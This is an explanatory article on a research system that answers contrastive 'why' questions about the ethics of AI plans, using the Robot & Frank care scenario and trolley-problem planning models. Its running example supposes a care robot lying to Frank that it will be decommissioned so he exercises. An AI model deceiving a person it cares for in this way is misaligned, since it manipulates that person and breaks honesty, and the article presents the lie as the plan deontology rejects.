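# Answering why-questions about the ethics of an AI plan by generating alternative plans

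## What the method does and the planning terms it needs

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Engineers have used it to control drilling, run inspection missions with underwater vehicles and keep power networks within their limits. People who have to approve a plan, or live with it, may want to know why it contains one action rather than another, and sometimes they are worried about whether the choice was morally acceptable. Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of researchers in Freiburg, Ulm and London developed a system that answers such questions by generating the plan the questioner had in mind, judging it and the original plan by the same ethical principle, and printing a sentence on how the verdicts differ.

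*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that looks after an elderly man named Frank, a scenario taken from the film *Robot & Frank*. The robot has to get Frank to exercise so that he stays healthy. It can either beg him or lie to him that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. The lie would work because Frank has grown fond of the robot. The model of the situation assigns moral values to these outcomes and actions: Frank being healthy is good, Frank being unhealthy is bad, begging is neutral, and lying is bad in itself.

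Suppose the planner returns the plan in which the robot lies. A moderator, someone whose job is to examine the robot's behaviour, asks why the robot lies to Frank rather than begging him. The system turns this into a restriction on the planning problem: the new plan must contain the begging and must not contain the lie. The planner runs again and finds a plan in which the robot begs. The moderator has chosen to judge by deontology, which looks at whether the actions themselves are bad, and the system extracts one reason for each plan, written Bad(lying to Frank) and ¬Bad(begging Frank), where ¬ stands for "not". It then joins the two into a sentence. The first half reads "The original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad", and the second half adds that the alternative "is permissible because begging Frank is not bad". (At one point Krarup and colleagues describe begging as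 the original plan, but the printed sentence only makes sense with the lie first.)

The statement "lying to Frank is bad" comes from a label that a person gave the action beforehand, so it is not a discovery about lying. The useful information for the moderator is that a plan without the lie still gets Frank to exercise.

### Planners, states and plans

The planner is the program that searches for a plan. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), it typically uses heuristic search, trying actions in an order that depends on a rough estimate of how far each resulting situation is from the goal. A person usually writes the planner's input, a planning model with four parts.

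The first part is a set of state variables, each of which can take certain values. Frank's health, for instance, might be good or poor. A fact is a statement that a variable has a certain value, and a state describes the whole situation by giving every variable one value. The second part is a list of actions. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it brings about. The third part is the initial state, and the fourth is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that can be carried out from the initial state and ends in a state that satisfies the goal.

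The trolley problem fits into a small model of this kind. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, a 2018 workshop paper by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, describes the case with four variables: where the trolley is, which way the lever points, whether the five are alive and whether the one man is alive. At the start everybody is alive and the lever points towards the five. The bystander has one available action, pulling the lever, while the trolley moves on by itself at fixed times. If the goal is that the five survive, pulling the lever at the first moment is a complete plan with one action. An obvious why-question about this plan is why the bystander should pull the lever rather than leave it alone.

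Plans for practical problems quickly get long. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) use a toy warehouse with two robots, two pallets and six locations, and even this needs a plan of about a dozen timed actions, some of them overlapping. The work on ethics uses a simpler kind of planning. Actions take no time, happen one after another and always have the effects listed in the model, and the initial state and goal are known at the start. These are strong assumptions for a robot in somebody's home. In the model, begging always gets Frank onto his feet, but a real Frank might well refuse. A moderator who suspected that lying was more reliable than begging could not express this in the model.

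### Judging the plan as a whole

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to give machines some capacity for moral judgment, had mostly studied whether a single action was permissible. A planner makes a huge number of small decisions about which actions to include, and many mean little on their own. Lindner and colleagues give a more specific reason for judging the whole sequence of actions. A utilitarian who judged each action by itself would forbid any action that temporarily lowers utility, even if it were necessary to reach a much better final state.

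In a made-up example, a care robot has to wake Frank from his nap to get him to a medical check-up. Frank hates being woken (say, −1), but the check-up does him more good (say, +10). A rule that judged each step separately would leave him asleep because the first step is a loss, even though the plan as a whole does far more good than harm. The drawback of judging the whole plan is that, when consequences are what matters, its value is the value of its final state. A harm that occurs midway and is gone by the end therefore does not count unless the modeller carries a record of it forward to that state.

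What the verdict on a plan depends on is the ethical principle, and Lindner and colleagues formalise several. Three of them will do for a first acquaintance:

- Deontology demands that no action in the plan be bad in itself.
- Utilitarianism demands that the plan end in a state at least as good as any other state the agent could have reached.
- Do-no-harm demands that the plan cause no bad outcome that would have been absent had the agent left out some or all of its actions.

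In Frank's case, the verdict depends on which ethical principle the moderator chooses. Both plans end with Frank healthy, and the example assigns the badness of the lie only to the action. Utilitarianism and do-no-harm, which evaluate outcomes, would therefore permit both plans, and only deontology would distinguish between them. For the lie to count under the other two principles, the model would need an extra fact with a negative value, such as Frank being deceived.

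### What makes a question contrastive

A contrastive question has the form "Why A rather than B?", where A is something the plan contains and B, the contrast case, is the alternative the user has in mind. Much of the literature calls B the "foil". People often leave B unspoken, and the answer can then address a different contrast from the one they meant. Krarup and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, retell a story that Garfinkel used in 1982 about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other things, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Garfinkel concludes that an explanation is always relative to some contrast, and that stating the contrast removes the ambiguity.

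"Why did the robot lie to Frank?" can also imply different contrasts. If it means "rather than beg him", the answer concerns the means the robot used. If it means "rather than leave him in his armchair", the answer concerns his health. Even a question as short as "Why this plan?" implies a contrast. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, interprets it as short for "Why this plan, as opposed to all other plans?".

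Some evidence suggests that users of planners do ask questions this way. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why" and 11 with "how" or "what". When they sorted the questions by what the user wanted to know, about nine in ten were contrastive questions about a particular decision in the plan. The sample is small, but the count is so lopsided that the direction is hard to doubt. A plan gives the means to a goal but not the reasons for choosing them. The researchers attribute the questions to a mismatch between the plan and what the user expected, because the user either had a different plan in mind or had not managed to form one.

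This is also why a second plan is a better answer than an account of the planner's search. In *Explainable Planning*, the paper that started this line of work, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) point out that "because it got me closer to the goal" is true of practically any action in a plan, so it gives the questioner no useful information. The numbers that guide a heuristic search mean little to anyone who does not build planners. But users can inspect a plan that contains their own suggestion and compare it with the original.

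### The stages in order

In their 2020 paper, Krarup and colleagues define an explanation problem as E = ⟨Π, φ, σ, ε⟩, where Π is the planning model, φ is the plan that the planner produced for it, σ is the user's suggestion and ε is the ethical principle the user has chosen.

1. The user looks at the plan φ and asks why it contains A rather than B.
2. The system derives from the question a constraint that any acceptable alternative must satisfy, such as "beg Frank, and do not lie to him".
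3. A step known as compilation rewrites the planning model so that every plan for the new model satisfies the constraint, and the result is the restricted model (the HModel, for "hypothetical model", in the papers).
4. The same planner that made the original plan solves the restricted model and returns the alternative plan (the HPlan).
5. The system checks the alternative plan against the original model, to make sure that it would work in the actual situation.
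6. A component named the Ethical Explanation Generator judges both plans by the principle ε and extracts the reasons for each verdict.
7. The system combines the two sets of reasons into one contrastive sentence.
8. The user accepts the answer or makes a further suggestion, which the system can add on top of the earlier restriction.

Nothing in this list requires changes inside the planner. Krarup and colleagues describe the system as a wrapper around an existing planner, so that an organisation can keep the planner and the model it already trusts. The explanations cover only the model and the plans it allows and do not show how the planner searches.

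### Where the idea came from

The replanning half of the method goes back to Fox and two colleagues at King's College London. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had recently launched a programme on explainable AI that was mainly about machine learning. The three researchers argued that planning deserved the same attention and was better placed to succeed, because planners work from explicit models. They listed six questions that a planning system should be able to answer. The second was why the system had not done something else that the user would have done.

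Their worked example has two rovers that collect samples and take a picture. The user asks why Rover1 did not take a certain rock sample, a job the plan gives to Rover0. The researchers removed Rover0's sampling action from the model and ran the planner again. The new plan took about 63 time units instead of 53, so the first answer was that the alternative is slower. But Rover1 did everything in the new plan, and the next question was why. The researchers then required the plan to include Rover0, and the planner produced much the same plan with a pointless trip for Rover0 added. When they required Rover0 to achieve one of the goals, the planner could not find a plan. This revealed the underlying reason, which was that Rover0 could not reach the soil sample and did not carry the right camera for the picture, so the rock sample was the only job it could do. Finding this explanation took several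 rounds, and the researchers made at least one of the changes to the model by hand. They said the next step was a full formal treatment, in which the user's questions become new constraints for the planner. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) pursued the same approach and raised the practical difficulty that users might think of potentially infinite alternatives, so the system has to guide what they can ask.

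In all of this, "better" meant faster or cheaper. The ethical part came from Lindner and colleagues in Freiburg, who presented their work in Delft on 24 June 2018, at the first workshop on explainable planning held by ICAPS (2018), the main conference on automated planning and scheduling. They showed how to judge a whole plan by each of five ethical principles, and they predicted that a planner that could do this could also compare its plan with one a user suggested and explain which was morally preferable. They did not build the part that would turn a user's suggestion into a plan. Magazzeni, one of the people working on that part, was also an organiser of the workshop, according to its web page, ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), which lists the 2017 paper as related work.

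The next year, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) revised the Freiburg work, again in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, and added a stricter principle modelled on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. Lindner also published a 2019 paper with Katrin Möllney on extracting the reasons behind moral judgments (listed in *Felix Lindner Publications*). That paper supplied the last part the combined system needed.

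The 2020 paper about Frank combined the two lines of work. Lindner, by then in Ulm, wrote it with Krarup, Krivic and Long of King's College London. It is very short and omits most details of the implementation. Krarup and colleagues assumed that contrastive explanations help people understand the ethics of a plan, and said they would test this in user studies. The same four reported such a study in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), which covers both contrastive explanations and explanations of a single plan.

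## Writing the planning model and assigning moral values

To answer moral questions about a plan, the system needs a model that describes what can happen and assigns numbers to how good or bad each part of it is. The trolley problem is small enough to show such a model in full. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* uses a version with a railway conductor next to the lever and three true-or-false variables. *5willdie* means that the five people on the main track are going to die, *1willdie* means the same for the person on the side track, and *done* means that the conductor has made his choice. At the start only *5willdie* is true, and the goal is to make *done* true.

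The conductor has two actions, and neither has a precondition:

- *pull* makes *5willdie* false, *1willdie* true and *done* true.
- *refrain* makes *done* true and changes nothing else.

*Done* is an odd goal, since nobody wants a choice to be over for its own sake, but both *pull* and *refrain* reach it. Each is therefore a complete plan with one action, and only the moral values can distinguish them. If the goal were that the five survive, every plan would contain *pull*. A user who asked "Why pull the lever rather than refrain?" would then get no alternative plan, because refraining does not reach the goal. The 2019 model by Lindner and colleagues has this goal. They still judge what they call "the empty plan", in which the bystander does nothing, although by their own definition it is not a plan for that goal. A modeller who wants people to ask about an option has to choose a goal that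 the option can reach.

### The utility function

The second layer is a utility function, written u: A ∪ F → ℝ. It gives a real number to every action in the set A and every fact in the set F. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good. For deontology three labels would be enough, since that principle only asks whether an action is bad. Lindner and colleagues allow any real number because utilitarianism has to compare degrees of good and bad. These are the values in the 2022 model:

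| Action or fact | Moral value |
|---|---|
| The five will die | −5 |
| The five will not die | 5 |
| The one will die | −1 |
| The one will not die | 1 |
| The choice is made, or not yet made | 0 |
| *pull* | 0 |
| *refrain* | 0 |

The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it. After *pull*, the five will live, the one will die and the choice is made, which gives 5 − 1 + 0 = 4. After *refrain*, the sum is −5 + 1 + 0 = −4. These sums exclude the values of the actions, so the state after *pull* would still have a value of 4 if the modeller gave *pull* itself a value of −100.

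The five people are a single variable in the model, and the modeller set the value of their deaths to −5 directly rather than having the model calculate it from the number of people. If the modeller had given the group the same values as the one man, 1 for surviving and −1 for dying, both end states would total 0 and utilitarianism would permit either plan. The modeller also chose to give survival a positive value. If survival were worth 0 and the deaths were unchanged, the end states would be worth −1 and −5. Pulling the lever would still have the better outcome, so this choice matters only for a principle that compares the total with zero, as one condition of the principle of double effect does.

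Because the values are added together, a modeller who thinks that two harms are worse together than apart has to create an extra fact for the combination. To record temporary harms, Lindner and colleagues suggest harm facts that become true when the harm happens and stay true permanently. For a robot that wakes Frank from his nap, this could be a variable *hasBeenWoken* with a moral value of −1. Waking him sets it to true, and no action can reset it.

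### An action's value need not match its effects

In the table, *pull* is neutral although one of its direct effects, the death of the man on the side track, has a value of −1. Lindner and colleagues deliberately allow an action's value to differ from the values of its effects, even when all the effects are bad, because deontology treats actions as good or bad in themselves, whatever they lead to. If the software calculated an action's value from its effects, deontology would become another way of judging consequences.

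The robot example from Krarup and colleagues has the opposite mismatch, because the lie is bad in itself but makes Frank healthy, which is good. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to enforce consistency where it is desirable, and they add that sometimes it is not. The drawback is that the software cannot detect a careless label. If a modeller forgets to mark an action as bad, the model still runs, and the action is judged deontologically permissible.

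*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* contains a misprint that matters to anyone rebuilding the system. The prose correctly defines an action or fact as bad if its value is below zero, but the formal definition gives the condition for Bad(p) as 0 < u(p), which is the condition for Good(p). A system programmed with this definition would count the survival of the five as bad and would not count lying to Frank as bad. The same misprint appears in Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, published three years earlier, so it was probably copied from there. The verdicts in both papers fit the correct condition, u(p) < 0.

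### Letting the tram move by itself

In the 2022 model, the man's fate is a direct effect of pulling the lever. The 2019 model by Lindner and colleagues splits the same case into more steps. The tram can be at its start, on the left track or on the right track, and pulling only switches the lever between left and right. The deaths come from *advance*, an exogenous event, which is a change that happens at fixed times without any action by the agent. The lever initially points right, towards the five, and *advance* happens at time points 1 and 2.

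1. At time 0 the bystander pulls the lever, which now points left.
2. At time 1 the tram leaves its starting position and, because of the lever, rolls onto the left track.
3. At time 2 the tram hits the man on the left track.

If the bystander does nothing, the tram rolls onto the right track at time 1 and kills the five people at time 2. Lindner and colleagues give life and death the values they had in the 2022 model and give zero to the lever, the tram and the act of pulling, so the two end states are again worth 4 and −4.

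An event must happen at its scheduled time if its conditions hold and it would change the state. Events scheduled for the same time may not interfere with one another. If the plan is shorter than the timetable, the system adds empty actions to extend it until the last event is over.

This last rule allows the model to include delayed harm. In a made-up example, a care robot puts a pan of oil on a hot stove and finishes its plan by bringing Frank his newspaper. The oil catches fire two steps later. If the model ended with the robot's last action, the final state would not include the fire. With a timed event for the fire, the model continues past that action, and the ethical principle is applied to a final state that includes the fire.

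Timed events also create deadlines. In the 2019 model, the bystander can save the five only by pulling at time 0, because one step later the tram is already on their track. The 2022 model has no such deadline. Since neither action has a precondition, the conductor can refrain first and pull afterwards, and the five still live. The paper excludes this plan by considering only the shortest plans. A modeller could also exclude it by adding the precondition that *done* is false.

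### What counts as causing a death

The principle of do-no-harm depends on whether the plan caused a bad fact, and the two models need different tests for this. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, a plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. Applied to the 2019 model, this test would not count the bystander as causing the man's death, because pulling the lever affects only the lever, and the death is the effect of an event rather than an action. In the simpler system, the modeller therefore has to list the death as an effect of the action.

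Lindner and colleagues instead replace actions in the plan with empty ones, run the model again and check whether the harm still occurs. Without the pull, the man lives, so the pull counts as a cause of his death even though an event comes between them.

The simpler test's verdict can also depend on a listed effect that changes nothing in the model. Suppose a modeller added *5willdie* to the effects of *refrain*, perhaps to make the description more complete. No state would change, because *5willdie* is already true at that point. But the five deaths would now be an effect of an action in the plan, so do-no-harm would forbid the conductor to refrain. The 2019 test would not be affected, because the five die whether or not *refrain* is in the plan.

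### The footbridge

The 2019 paper pairs the lever case with a well-known variant in which a trolley is heading for five workers, and the only way to stop it is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track, which kills him. Lindner and colleagues need only two variables to model this. The big man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the five workers are either alive or dead. At the start, the big man is on the bridge and the workers are alive. The goal is for the workers to be alive at the end.

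The agent's one action, *push*, requires the big man to be on the bridge and leaves him dead on the track. *Advance* happens once, at time 1, and kills the five men if the big man is still on the bridge. The facts have the same values as before: 5 if the five men are alive and −5 if they are dead, 1 if the big man is on the bridge and −1 if he is dead on the track. The end state is therefore worth 4 if the agent pushes and −4 if not, as in the lever case. The only new value is −1, for *push*.

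Many people who would pull the lever would not push the man. In these models, deontology also permits pulling and forbids pushing, but only because the researchers assigned *pull* a moral value of 0 and *push* a value of −1. The verdict therefore does not explain why the two cases differ.

The events in the two cases also differ in a way that does not depend on those two numbers. One way to test whether a harm is a means to the goal or only a side effect is to delete it from the effects of the plan's actions and check whether the plan still reaches the goal. If *push* no longer leaves the big man dead on the track, he stays on the bridge, the trolley runs on and the five die, so his death was a means. In the lever case, the five survive whether or not the man on the side track dies, so his death is a side effect.

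A footbridge model in the style of 2022 would lose the information that the trolley stops because it hits the man. *Push* would make *5willdie* false and *1willdie* true, just as *pull* does, so the two cases would differ only in the action's name and moral value.

But even the 2019 version depends on how the modeller divides up the facts. "Dead on the track" is a single value that combines the man's position with whether he is alive. Suppose instead that one variable recorded his position and another recorded whether he was alive, and that the trolley stopped whenever he was on the track. If we deleted his death from the effects of *push*, he would still be on the track and the five would still survive. His death would therefore count as a side effect, and only his position on the track, which few people would call bad in itself, would be a means. A principle that forbids harm only when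 it is a means would then permit the push instead of forbidding it, even though the principle and the values assigned to life and death had not changed.

### When the model disagrees with the textbooks

Lindner and Möllney discuss a similar problem, using a symmetric trolley case with one person on each track. They give both pulling the lever and refraining a value of zero, so deontology permits either. They concede that this disagrees with many textbooks, which claim that deontology forbids pulling the lever. They write that a modeller can get the textbook verdict by giving pulling a negative value, and that this is justified if the modeller believes that pulling the lever and causing the person's death are the same act.

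In the 2022 model, this means changing one entry in the table. With *pull* at −1, deontology forbids pulling, while the end states stay at 4 and −4 and the utilitarian verdict does not change. A modeller who thinks standing by is also wrong could put *refrain* at −1 too, and deontology would then forbid everything the conductor can do. Lindner and Möllney conclude that moral judgment depends on how people conceive of a situation as well as on the principles they apply to it. That seems right, and it limits what a verdict from such a system can show. "Deontology permits pulling the lever" means only that deontology permits it if pulling is not bad in itself, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is.

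### Who should supply the values

The researchers made up the values in their papers, which is fine for a thought experiment. For a real robot, Krarup and colleagues think that relying on the users' own model could ease worries about the ethics of outside systems. However, the person asking the question may not own the model. The conductor can choose a principle and suggest another action, but he can't include different moral values in an explanation problem. If he believes that pulling the lever is wrong in itself, he can't say so in his question, and he will get the answer that pulling is not bad. It would help if users could at least see the table of values next to the explanation, and ideally change an entry and ask again.

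One table may not serve every principle. The Freiburg approach uses a single utility function, and each principle uses only the numbers it needs. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, a study of planning when moral theories conflict, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues hold that each theory needs a different representation.

The other obstacle is the amount of work. The trolley model needs eight numbers, but a household robot might have hundreds of actions and facts, and the right value for many of them depends on the circumstances. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), in *Principles2Plan*, give the example of a driverless car that could take an unauthorised shortcut. Doing good might justify the shortcut if the passenger urgently needs a hospital, but hardly if he is on a leisure trip. *Principles2Plan* is a prototype from the University of New South Wales in which a large language model drafts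 the ethical rules and a person corrects them. It works in four steps:

1. The user uploads the planning model, describes the starting situation and any assumptions, and names general principles such as beneficence or privacy.
2. The language model proposes rules in plain English that apply these principles to the case, with a reason for each. A rule also has ethical features, such as dishonesty as a negative one. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules and gives each feature a significance from 1 to 5.
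3. The language model translates the rules into a planning language with ethical constructs, and the user checks this code against the rules. Another program then converts it into ordinary planning code in which actions have costs.
4. A standard planner produces one plan with the rules and one without them, and the user sees the two side by side.

The numbers from 1 to 5 serve much the same purpose as the moral values in the trolley model, and a person still makes the final decision on them. But the planner treats them as costs, and a planner that minimizes total cost will still pick a dishonest action if every honest alternative costs more. Deontology as Lindner and colleagues define it would reject any plan with a bad action, however high the cost of the alternatives. The rules would therefore need some translation before the Freiburg principles could be applied to them.

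There is little evidence that the drafts are good. Zhong and colleagues report no user study of the prototype. They cite two figures from earlier work on the underlying method, which used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a language model from early 2025. The generated rules scored 0.82 for similarity on Sentence-BERT, a tool that measures how close two sentences are in meaning, and code generation succeeded in 82.2 per cent of cases. The researchers call these results "not exceptional", and newer language models may well do better.

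The second figure means that more than one attempt in six failed, which is tolerable only if somebody notices the failures. The first figure has little to do with whether a rule is morally sound, because two rules can share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings if one contains a "not". A rule can also closely resemble a model answer that was itself poor. The method therefore depends heavily on the person who reviews the rules and the code. Zhong and colleagues assume that this person has a basic grasp of automated planning and its standard language, but they admit that their intended experts, such as people who work in elderly care, probably do not.

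## Choosing an ethical principle and judging a plan by it

Judging whether a plan is permissible requires an ethical principle as well as a table of moral values. The principle is a formal test that takes a model, its moral values and a plan, and returns "permissible" or "impermissible". Lindner and colleagues define six of these tests in their 2019 paper. The 2022 system uses three of them (deontology, utilitarianism and a simplified version of do-no-harm).

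In the definitions below, a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ are the plan's actions in order, sₙ is its final state, and u is the utility function that holds the moral values.

### Deontology and utilitarianism

Deontology permits a plan if and only if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ in it. One bad action makes the whole plan impermissible, however much good the other actions do. An empty plan is always permissible, because inaction counts as neutral.

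Utilitarianism permits a plan if and only if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the agent could have reached. In both trolley cases, this compares an end state worth 4 with one worth −4. Read literally, the definition would also include the starting state of the lever case, where all six people are still alive and the total is 6, which no plan could match. Lindner and colleagues count only the states that remain after the tram has finished moving, since the bystander cannot stop it.

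The principle is very demanding because the better state s′ does not have to satisfy the goal. Suppose a care robot's goal is to bring Frank his newspaper, and it could also water his plants, which the modeller values at +1. A plan that only delivers the newspaper is then impermissible, although it harms nobody. If the best reachable state does not satisfy the goal, every plan for that goal is impermissible.

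### Do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle

Do-no-harm permits a plan if and only if every bad fact that holds in the final state sₙ would still hold at the end no matter which subset of the plan's actions was replaced with empty ones. If a replacement prevents a later action from running, the simulation skips that action and continues.

Rules simpler than trying every subset of the plan's actions miss some harms. Removing one action at a time is not enough. Suppose a robot gives Frank two sleeping pills, and either one alone would make him groggy. He is still groggy whichever pill is removed, so only removing both shows that the robot was responsible. Removing the whole plan is not enough either. Suppose Frank's front door is unlocked at the start, which is bad. The robot locks it, then unlocks it to take in a parcel and leaves it unlocked. The door would also be unlocked if the whole plan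 were removed, but it would be locked if only the second action were removed. Lindner and colleagues want a plan like this to fail because the second action turned a harmless state into a harmful one. They contrast this with a 1994 proposal by Weld and Etzioni, which accepts a harm at the end if it already held at the start.

The Asimovian principle also covers harm that the agent fails to prevent. It permits a plan if and only if, for every bad fact in sₙ, no alternative plan would have ended without that fact. Leaving out actions is one way to make an alternative plan, so any plan that satisfies this principle also satisfies do-no-harm.

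An alternative "plan" here need not reach the goal. In the 2019 lever model, the goal is that the five survive, and every plan that achieves it kills the man on the side track. If alternatives had to reach the goal, his death would be unavoidable and pulling the lever would be permissible. But Lindner and colleagues say it is impermissible, and their proof about the principle also omits the requirement to reach the goal.

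### Harm as a means

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids harm as a means but allows it as a side effect, which is the difference between the footbridge and lever cases. It permits a plan if and only if no bad fact in sₙ is a means to a goal fact. A fact m is a means to a goal fact e if e holds in sₙ and deleting the effect m from some subset of the plan's actions, while keeping the actions themselves in the plan, would make e false at the end.

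In the 2018 workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues reached this definition by criticising an earlier one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, had sketched a rule for ordinary planners in which one effect is a means to another if some action needs the first as a precondition and a later action brings about the second. Lindner and colleagues apply this rule to a robot that announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and then Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and serving Alice comes later, so the 2017 rule makes Bob's wish for tea a means to Alice having hers. But if Bob's wish is deleted from the effects of the announcement, Alice still gets her tea and only Bob goes without.

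Here too the definition has to consider subsets. If a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that an object is visible, the object stays visible unless one deletes the light from both actions. But deleting every occurrence can also mislead. If the robot presses a toggle switch twice, the lamp ends in the same state when both presses are removed, but not when only one is.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, even though it objects to fewer kinds of harm. Lindner and colleagues construct an example in which the harm will occur whatever the agent does, but the plan reaches its goal only because its own action brings the harm about earlier.

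Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main definition, which they use in their logical system, instead requires removing the people and things involved in one effect and checking whether the other effect still occurs. This would help with a weakness of the footbridge model, where the big man's death stops counting as a means if the modeller records his position separately from whether he is alive. With the man removed, nothing stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means however the modeller divides the facts. But the method can remove too much. In their own example of hitting a window with a bat, removing both objects leaves no window to break. They call the definition "far from perfect".

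### Double effect

The principle of double effect is an old doctrine about actions with both good and bad results. In the version by Lindner and colleagues, a plan is permissible if and only if it meets five conditions:

1. Deontology permits the plan.
2. At least one goal fact has a value above zero.
3. No goal fact has a value below zero.
4. Do-no-instrumental-harm permits the plan.
5. The final state has a total value above zero: u(sₙ) > 0.

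Conditions 2 and 3 are about the agent's intentions, which in this model are the same as its goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent intentions separately, so their system can distinguish two agents who do the same thing with different aims. They also require that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, but they leave this out of the formal version because it needs difficult reasoning about what might have been.

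Applying all six principles to the two trolley cases gives these verdicts:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Asimovian principle | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
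| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible | permissible |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

Lindner and colleagues state all the verdicts on pulling and pushing. For doing nothing, they state only the verdicts of utilitarianism, do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle, but the other three follow from the definitions. Doing nothing fails double effect because the end state is worth −4, so the agent on the footbridge may neither push nor do nothing. Defenders of the doctrine are unlikely to intend this result. The formal definition assumes that the plan reaches its goal, so it is probably safest not to apply it to inaction. The Asimovian principle leaves the agent without a permissible option in both cases, because each death is avoidable on its own even though the agent cannot avoid them all.

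Deontology, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect all permit pulling and forbid pushing, as many people do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue for double effect partly because it matches people's judgments. They cite a 2007 experiment by Hauser and colleagues in which many participants made choices that fitted the doctrine, whatever their ethical views or background. But all three principles match common intuitions in these two cases, so the match is no reason to choose one over the others. Deontology differs from the other two if the modeller gives *push* a value of 0 instead of −1. It then permits the push, while the other two still forbid it because the man's death is a means.

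Even when principles give the same verdict, their explanations differ, which matters to a user who has asked for reasons. For example, pushing is wrong under deontology because the act is bad in itself, but under do-no-harm it is wrong because it causes a death.

### Where double effect puts its zero

Condition 5 compares a total with zero, so the result can depend on what the modeller counts as zero. Another modeller might find it more natural to value survival at 0 instead of 5 and 1, since people who are not run over gain nothing.

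The end states are then worth −1 after pulling and −5 after doing nothing. Double effect forbids pulling because the plan fails conditions 2 and 5. It fails condition 2 because the goal fact, that the five are alive, is worth 0, so the plan has no good goal. It fails condition 5 because the final state is worth less than zero. The two modellers can therefore get opposite verdicts even if they agree completely about how bad the deaths are.

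The same problem can also make a plan satisfy condition 5 when it otherwise would not. Suppose we add to the model a crowd on a distant platform. Their safety is worth 10, and no action can affect them. Every end state then gains 10 points, so even letting the five die satisfies the condition, with a total of 6.

A simple repair would be to compare the final state with the one that results from doing nothing. Pulling would pass on either set of values (4 against −4, or −1 against −5), and the crowd's value would cancel out. Condition 2 could likewise compare the goal fact with its opposite. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rule is close to this. For each moment up to a time limit, it adds the values of the facts that the action starts and subtracts the values of those it ends. In the 2022 lever model, pulling starts a fact worth −1 and ends one worth −5, which gives −1 − (−5) = 4 per moment,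 whatever survival is worth. Their rule also requires the sum to exceed a positive threshold, so a modeller can require the good to outweigh the bad by a clear margin.

### Two tests for causing harm

The do-no-harm principle in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* replaces the search through subsets with the simpler test for causation, which checks only whether the bad fact holds at the end and some action had it as an effect. Neither paper shows when this test agrees with the counterfactual test of 2019, but we can derive this briefly for models like those of 2022, where there are no timed events and an action always has the same effects.

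Take a bad fact that holds at the end of the plan.

- **No action adds it.** The fact must have held from the start, and no action can have removed it, because nothing would have brought it back. Leaving out actions therefore cannot remove it either. Under both tests, the plan did not cause it.
- **An action adds it, and it did not hold at the start.** Leaving out the whole plan would avoid it. Under both tests, the plan caused it.
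- **An action adds it, and it held at the start, but some action removed it along the way.** Keep the plan up to the last removal and leave out everything after that. The fact is then false at the end, so the plan caused it under both tests.
- **An action adds it, and it held at the start and no action ever removed it.** No subset of the plan would make it false, so by the 2019 test the plan did not cause it. By the 2022 test it did, because an action has the fact among its effects.

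The two tests therefore disagree only when the harm is present from the start, the plan never removes it, and an action adds it again. This happens when a conductor refrains from pulling and the modeller has listed the five deaths among the effects of *refrain*. A modeller who never lists such redundant effects can use the simpler test without changing any verdict.

The equivalence does not hold in models with timed events, as the 2019 lever case showed, or in models with conditional effects, which occur only if some condition holds. Suppose gas is leaking in Frank's kitchen from the start. The robot takes the battery out of the shut-off valve and then presses the valve's button, which stops the leak only if the battery is in place. No action has the leak as an effect, so by the 2022 test the robot did not cause it to continue. By the 2019 test it did, because the button would have stopped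 the leak if the robot had left the battery in. The counterfactual test is the better choice for any model in which an agent can do harm by disabling a safeguard.

### How hard it is to reach a verdict

Lindner and colleagues also prove how the worst-case time to check a plan grows with the plan's size. The check is easy for deontology because the program reads through the plan once and looks up the value of each action. This takes time proportional to the plan's length, which is well within polynomial time.

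Deciding whether a plan is permissible under do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete. A single well-chosen subset of actions or effects is enough to show that a plan is impermissible, and it can be checked quickly by simulating the plan without them. Showing that a plan is permissible requires ruling out every subset, and no known method is fast in every case. A plan with 12 actions has 4,096 subsets, which a computer can try quickly, but one with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion. Double effect is in this class only because of its fourth condition, as the other four are easy to check.

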